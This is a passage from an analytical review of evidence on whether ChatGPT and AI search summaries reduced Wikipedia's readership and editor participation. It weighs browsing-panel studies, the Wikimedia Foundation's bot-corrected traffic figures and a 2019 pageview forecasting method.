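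The second model is more informative because it lets each kind of page grow at its own rate. Its result suggests that ChatGPT did not noticeably change how editors divide their time between articles and everything else. It can't show whether ChatGPT reduced editing overall, because the difference between articles and discussions would have stayed the same if people had stopped editing both at the same rate. The study also leaves out people who edit without an account.

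AI tools are also making edits a less reliable sign of how many people take part. In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied WikiVault, a tool that a Korean Wikipedia editor built with a language model. People use it mainly to translate articles from English. Only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but they used it to produce 11.1% of the Korean edition's new articles and 27% of its added text. New material arrived faster than volunteers could review it, and the community eventually limited the tool's use. An edition could lose many of its volunteers and still grow if a few of the remaining ones used such a tool.

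### Following people as they take up chatbots

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) looked for substitution by comparing the same people's browsing before and after they started using a chatbot. Their paper, *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, uses desktop records from 2022 and 2023 from Comscore, a company that tracks the browsing of a large panel of volunteers.

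Padilla and colleagues counted someone as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks in which they used ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard. They found 2,041 adopters who were active throughout the study. They compared the people who started in a given week with people who had not started yet but later did. This is better than a comparison with people who never used a chatbot, who may differ from adopters in many other ways. They also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, to separate changes in habits from changes in how much someone used the computer.

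Adopters' use of search engines fell only about 20 weeks after they took up ChatGPT. From then on, they made 7.1 fewer searches a week than expected, a drop of 21.7% from their earlier average. The delay counts against some alternative explanations. For example, a new job might lead someone to take up ChatGPT and change their browsing in the same month, but it is harder to see why their browsing would change five months later.

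The study gives a separate estimate for Wikipedia. It counts URL calls, the requests that a browser sends to a site, and includes only people who made at least ten calls to Wikipedia during the year.

| Site | People | Weekly calls before adoption | Change from week 20 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1,634 | 13.9 | −1.1 | −12.2 to +10.0 |
| Stack Overflow | 287 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.3 to +0.03 |
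| Reddit | 1,488 | 14.4 | +12.7 | −11.1 to +36.6 |

Padilla and colleagues report "no effects on Wikipedia", but the interval runs from a loss of 88% to a gain of 72%, so they can't rule out that adopters nearly stopped using Wikipedia or used it far more. The interval is so wide because Wikipedia use is very uneven. At least three quarters of the weekly counts before adoption were zero, while a few people made very many calls. For a 10% loss to be statistically significant, the study would have needed roughly sixty times as many people.

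Because of the same uncertainty, the data do not show that Wikipedia and Stack Overflow fared differently. The estimated loss for Stack Overflow is about 69%, which is significant only at the 10% level and is well inside the range for Wikipedia. It could still be true, as Padilla and colleagues suggest, that chatbots replaced Stack Overflow but not Wikipedia because early models often got facts wrong and people still wanted an authoritative source.

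The adjustment for general computer use is also open to some doubt, because it assumes that chatbots had no effect on visits to email, shopping and news sites. From week 20, the estimated fall in those visits was 778 calls a week (standard error 825), more than the earlier average of 649. This estimate is too imprecise to show an effect or rule one out.

### What happens to searches and links

Most readers reach Wikipedia through a search engine, so a lasting drop in searching could matter even where the direct estimate is too imprecise to use. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,394 people in Comscore data who took up chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. These people searched more around the time they started and visited a wider range of websites for weeks afterwards, which seems at first to contradict the drop. But Gholami and colleagues warn that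 people may take up a chatbot just when they have a complicated task, which would send them to more websites anyway.

The two studies mostly cover different periods after adoption. Gholami and colleagues' estimates stop at 12 weeks, whereas the decline that Padilla and colleagues found began around week 20. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found both patterns in the same households. In Comscore data from October 2024 to July 2025, searches rose briefly when a household adopted ChatGPT, then fell by about 39% of the earlier average in weeks 20 to 30. A study that stops after three months could easily miss the decline.

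By that time ChatGPT could search the web and link to its sources, so it could also send readers to websites, but it rarely did. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. These figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many questions and people also use ChatGPT for tasks, such as drafting a letter, that would never have led to a website. Still, nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT followed no recorded links from it in ten months.

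Reference sites received a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. But ChatGPT refers far fewer visitors than Google, so a reference site could still lose visitors overall. Shi and colleagues report on reference sites as a group, so their figures do not show how many of the visitors went to Wikipedia.

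## The Wikimedia Foundation's traffic figures and its use of research

The Wikimedia Foundation can see traffic data that outside researchers can't. On 17 October 2025, Marshall Miller, a senior director of product at the Foundation, reported in a post called "New User Trends on Wikipedia" that human pageviews were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

### How the Foundation arrived at 8%

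Around May 2025, the Foundation noticed unusually high, apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, an investigation found bots designed to evade detection. The Foundation updated its detection system and used it to relabel the traffic from March to August 2025. The relabelled data showed the 8% fall.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people made 100 million requests a day in May 2024 and 92 million in May 2025, when hidden bots added another 10 million. The uncorrected count for 2025 would be 102 million, so an 8% fall in reading would look like a 2% rise.

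A correction can also make a fall look too large. The Foundation relabelled its 2025 traffic but compared it with 2024 traffic labelled by the older, more lenient system. If 3 million of the 100 million requests in 2024 came from bots that the old system missed, and the new system removed all such bots in 2025, human requests fell from 97 million to 92 million, or about 5%. If instead the old system missed no bots in 2024 and the new system missed 3 million bot requests in 2025, human requests fell from 100 million to 89 million, or 11%. The Foundation probably could not have relabelled the 2024 traffic, because it deletes its detailed logs after 90 days.

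On Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Foundation staff and volunteers track technical work, *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* describes a rise in apparently human pageviews from October to November that probably came largely from automated traffic. Views from Vietnam rose by about 260% and those from Hong Kong and the Philippines more than doubled, while the other large countries looked normal. Unique devices also rose, and Vietnam, which normally contributes about 1%, accounted for about 20% of the increase. Counting devices instead of pageviews therefore does not solve the problem.

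Wikimedia staff were still working on the affected data in April 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. That month a little-known article, "Nahui Ollin", became the most viewed on English Wikipedia. In *"Nahui Ollin" is enwiki's top-viewed article in April 2026*, one person who looked into it concluded that somebody was using bots to inflate its view count. Most of the requests came through internet providers known for hosting residential proxies, which make a bot's requests look as if they come from people's homes.

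The 2025 correction does not change the results of the twelve-edition study or of Lyu and colleagues' study of similar articles, because their data end around the end of 2023. But similar bots may have gone unnoticed in those years. If these bots made up a growing share of recorded traffic, they would hide a loss of readers in a before-and-after comparison, though a steady share would have little effect.

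The AI Overviews study is less exposed to bot traffic because it counted only visits from search engines. In November 2025, the suspicious growth was in views with no recorded origin, which rose by 30%, while views from search engines and other known sources looked quite normal. Bots can fake an origin, but the ones behind this growth apparently did not.

### The Foundation's explanation

Miller wrote that the Foundation "believes" the fall reflects how generative AI and social media have changed the way people look for information, especially now that search engines answer questions directly. Miller did not estimate how much of the fall is due to ChatGPT, or separate the effect of chatbots from that of AI Overviews and social media. The interpretation is reasonable, but it is based on a trend without a control group. 404 Media presented it as fact in a headline stating that AI "is causing"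 the decline.

The Wikimedia Foundation sounded more certain by spring 2026, when its draft annual plan for 2026–27 described the decline as "not a temporary phenomenon, but a structural shift". The Foundation emphasises Google, which it says has historically brought nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors. That is higher than the 77.5% of outside arrivals that Piccardi and colleagues traced to all search engines in 2021, although some arrivals with no recorded origin may also have started with a search.

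A fall in visits from Google could have several causes. People may be asking ChatGPT instead of searching, or they may be searching as before but reading Google's AI summary instead of clicking through to Wikipedia. Google may also be ranking Wikipedia lower. Google has defended itself by saying that total clicks to websites have held steady, but a total for all websites cannot show which of these happened to Wikipedia.

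The Foundation has data that could help separate these causes. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Monitor and investigate movement trends*, staff regularly review figures from Google Search Console, Google's reporting service for website owners. During 2026 they added "impressions", the number of times Wikipedia appeared in search results, to these reviews. If people were leaving Google for ChatGPT, impressions should fall, whereas if they were reading AI summaries instead of clicking, impressions could hold steady while the share of them that led to a visit fell.

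Even this test would need care, since impressions also depend on what people search for and where Google places Wikipedia. Staff found inconsistencies caused by mixing two counting methods. One counts Wikipedia once when several of its pages appear in the same results, and the other counts every page. Staff send their analysis to the Foundation's leaders in regular briefs, so outsiders mostly see the conclusions.

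The Foundation expects the decline to continue. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), a volunteer's guide to the new plan, lists a target of keeping the drop in pageviews from Google below 10% by the end of December. Another target is to find a reliable way to tell whether the Foundation's own efforts bring in more people.

### Pageviews over the past decade

In *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay, Christophe Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, reports that annual pageviews across all the Foundation's projects fell 9%, from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users rose 83%. He thinks AI is getting too much of the blame, calling it "an accelerant, not the fire", and argues that younger people scroll through fragments instead of searching for articles.

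His totals fit a recent cause, such as AI summaries, better than a gradual change in young people's habits. If pageviews in 2025 were 8% below those of 2024, the total for 2024 was about 192 billion, almost the same as in 2016. Nearly all of the nine-year fall would then have happened in the final year. This is only a rough check, because the 8% covers Wikipedia alone and only part of the year.

Changes in bot detection complicate both interpretations. The Foundation introduced more sophisticated detection in 2020, so totals from before then include more bots labelled as human. Human traffic may have grown between 2016 and 2024 even though the totals barely changed. Stricter detection rules in 2025 may account for part of the final drop.

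Henner also cites an estimate from the analytics company Similarweb that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 1.1 billion, or 23%, between 2022 and 2025. That is a much steeper fall than the Foundation's totals suggest. Visits and pageviews are different measures, but both figures could be right only if people came to view considerably more pages per visit.

*Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. Villa sampled 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 subjects that English Wikipedia's editors consider most important and tracked views of their articles in eight languages. Between April 2025 and March 2026, these articles had 26% fewer monthly views than in 2016–2019. Views fell least in English, by 15%, and most in Spanish and Portuguese.

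The pattern was very similar across languages. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while those on people and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages. ChatGPT might produce such a pattern, since students can easily ask a chatbot about algebra or chemistry. But they can also turn to YouTube, and Villa's comparison of topics starts years before ChatGPT existed. It does not show whether science articles began losing readers before November 2022 or only after.

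The differences between languages are harder to explain if ChatGPT is the main cause. Villa points out that English speakers have taken up chatbots in large numbers and that the best models are developed in English, yet English Wikipedia lost the least traffic. He thinks language models are probably the biggest factor but explicitly draws no conclusions. One alternative explanation he looked into is that Google favours up-to-date articles. In English, the 10% of articles with the most recent substantial edits lost about 7% of their views, compared with 34% for the 10% that had gone longest without one. In Japanese there was almost no difference between the two groups.

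Editors also tend to update articles that people are reading, so recent editing may be a result of steady readership as much as a cause of it.

### Editors and new accounts

In its March 2026 bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) said that a drop in readers "is impacting the number of accounts created and contributions to our sites". It also announced a future experiment to measure how many readers create accounts, and whether the rate depends on how they reached the site. The Foundation therefore asserted a link between reading and participation before it had finished measuring how often reading leads to participation.

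The Wikimedia Foundation's draft annual plan estimates that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion monthly readers, using unique devices as a stand-in, and 273,000 editors, or one for every 5,500 readers. The editor figure is an average for the year to June 2025, so it doesn't show a trend. Because so few readers edit, which readers leave matters more than how many. If editors fell in proportion to an 8% loss of readers, Wikipedia would have about 22,000 fewer, but someone who wanted only a date and now gets it from Google was probably never likely to edit.

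The number of new accounts has fallen 36% since 2016. Henner puts the decline at about 5% a year, after growth of about 10% a year from 2008 to 2015. The decline began well before ChatGPT's release, and a nine-year average cannot show whether it sped up afterwards.

Restrictions on creating accounts may explain some of the fall in new accounts, since tighter restrictions would reduce the number even if just as many readers wanted to join. Foundation staff examined these restrictions, including lists of banned usernames and filters against abuse, when they looked into registrations in late 2024, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate trends in movement metrics*.

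Volunteers and the Foundation differ on how worrying this is. An opinion piece in The Signpost in June 2026 argued that there are "still plenty of humans to write the encyclopedia". The Foundation's draft annual plan, however, says Wikipedia is not replacing administrators and other volunteers with special powers fast enough. These volunteers usually have years of experience, so a shortage in 2026 partly reflects how many people joined long before ChatGPT.

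Editor statistics also change when the Foundation revises its methods. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Research and Decision Science/Movement Metrics* page links to monthly reports and public data going back years. In 2026 staff rewrote the calculations behind the contributor figures and updated the historical data. The new calculation alone lowered the reported number of newcomers who kept editing by 10–20% on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, two of Wikipedia's sister projects. A researcher who combined old and new versions of the data could mistake this change for a real decline.

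The predicted loss of volunteers is not clearly visible in the data. Fewer people are joining, but that was already true in 2016–2022. A loss of readers in 2025 could take years to reduce the number of experienced editors, so the 2026 count would be a poor test of the prediction.

### Forecasting what traffic would have been

Foundation staff developed a method in 2019 that might give a better answer on reading. Xie, Johnson and Gomez (2019), in *Detecting and Gauging Impact on Wikipedia Page Views*, forecast the traffic expected without an event and compared it with what actually happened. Their model is

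yₜ = μₜ + τₜ + βᵀxₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of pageviews on day *t*, μₜ is an underlying level that can drift over time, and τₜ captures weekly and seasonal patterns. The control series xₜ are other traffic figures that moved with yₜ before the event but that the event should not affect, β holds the weight given to each, and εₜ is random noise. The model estimates these relationships from up to 400 days of data before the event, then forecasts the next six weeks. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and forecast traffic.

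Xie and colleagues could check the method against a real experiment. In 2018 Wikipedia introduced page previews, small cards that appear when a reader points at a link. People who can read a preview click through to fewer articles, an effect the Foundation had already measured by giving previews to a small random share of readers. The forecast's controls included arrivals from search engines, which previews should not change.

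| Edition | Fall expected from the experiment | Fall estimated by the model | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 3.0% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| German | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.9% to 3.4% |

The model detected the fall in both editions, but its English estimate was about a third too low, and the interval around that estimate excluded the experimental result. Xie and colleagues call the estimates slightly conservative, which understates the error for English.

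The model did less well in a second test, on a video campaign the Foundation had run to promote Hindi Wikipedia. The campaign ran first online in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh and then on national television, and the model detected no significant effect from either phase. Its forecasts were typically off by 7.6% for the state and 10.2% for the country, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few percent.

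This test also bears on the studies that compare language editions. Hindi Wikipedia's traffic from other Indian states predicted its traffic from Madhya Pradesh better than Madhya Pradesh's traffic to other editions did. For India as a whole, adding the other editions to the forecast raised its typical error from 7.9% to 9.1%. Other editions may therefore be poor controls. Hindi is only one case, though, and the AI Overviews study compared articles on the same subjects, which should match better than whole editions do.

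Bayer contrasted this paper with the twelve-edition study. He knew it well, since Xie and colleagues thank him for guidance. Burtch and colleagues used a related method to study Stack Overflow's traffic, but neither the twelve-edition study nor Lyu and colleagues used one to study Wikipedia's.

The 2019 method would be harder to apply to ChatGPT than to page previews. Wikipedia switched previews on for everyone within days, whereas people took up ChatGPT over months and years. A six-week forecast from 30 November 2022 would end in mid-January 2023, before most of its eventual users had tried it, and a three-year forecast would be far less certain. Good controls are also scarce. Arrivals from search engines were a good control for previews, but ChatGPT might reduce those arrivals.

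### Research the Foundation reviews and funds

Bayer's review appeared in the Wikimedia Research Newsletter, which regularly covers outside studies of Wikipedia and also runs in The Signpost. In March 2025 the newsletter published a round-up of ten papers on ChatGPT's impact. Research on this subject covers AI-written text in articles and volunteers' opinions of AI as well as traffic, so the round-up does not amount to ten estimates of lost traffic. A review in the newsletter does not mean that the Foundation accepts a paper's conclusions.

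The Foundation also funds outside research through its Wikimedia Research Fund, including the University of Technology Sydney's project on generative AI and Wikipedia. The project gathered the views of Wikipedia volunteers and AI experts, mainly about whether information would remain reliable. It was not designed to measure usage, so it is not evidence either way on whether ChatGPT took readers from Wikipedia.

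*Research Report N° 13* (2025), from the Foundation's research team, Wikimedia Research, lists a reader survey in 11 languages, a survey of new editors and studies of how readers find information, but no study of ChatGPT's effect on traffic. The report also says that researchers run too few controlled experiments on Wikipedia and that funding and better infrastructure could encourage more. Donors and the Sloan Foundation fund the research team. In February 2026, a separate team at the Foundation was working on a project called "Content Reuse Attribution and Pageviews Research", according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

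The Foundation is not known to have funded or commissioned the main outside estimates, which are the twelve-edition study, Lyu and colleagues' comparison of articles, and the AI Overviews study. All three rely on traffic data that the Foundation collects and publishes. Piccardi and colleagues used the Foundation's private server logs to study how readers browse, but they did so in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.
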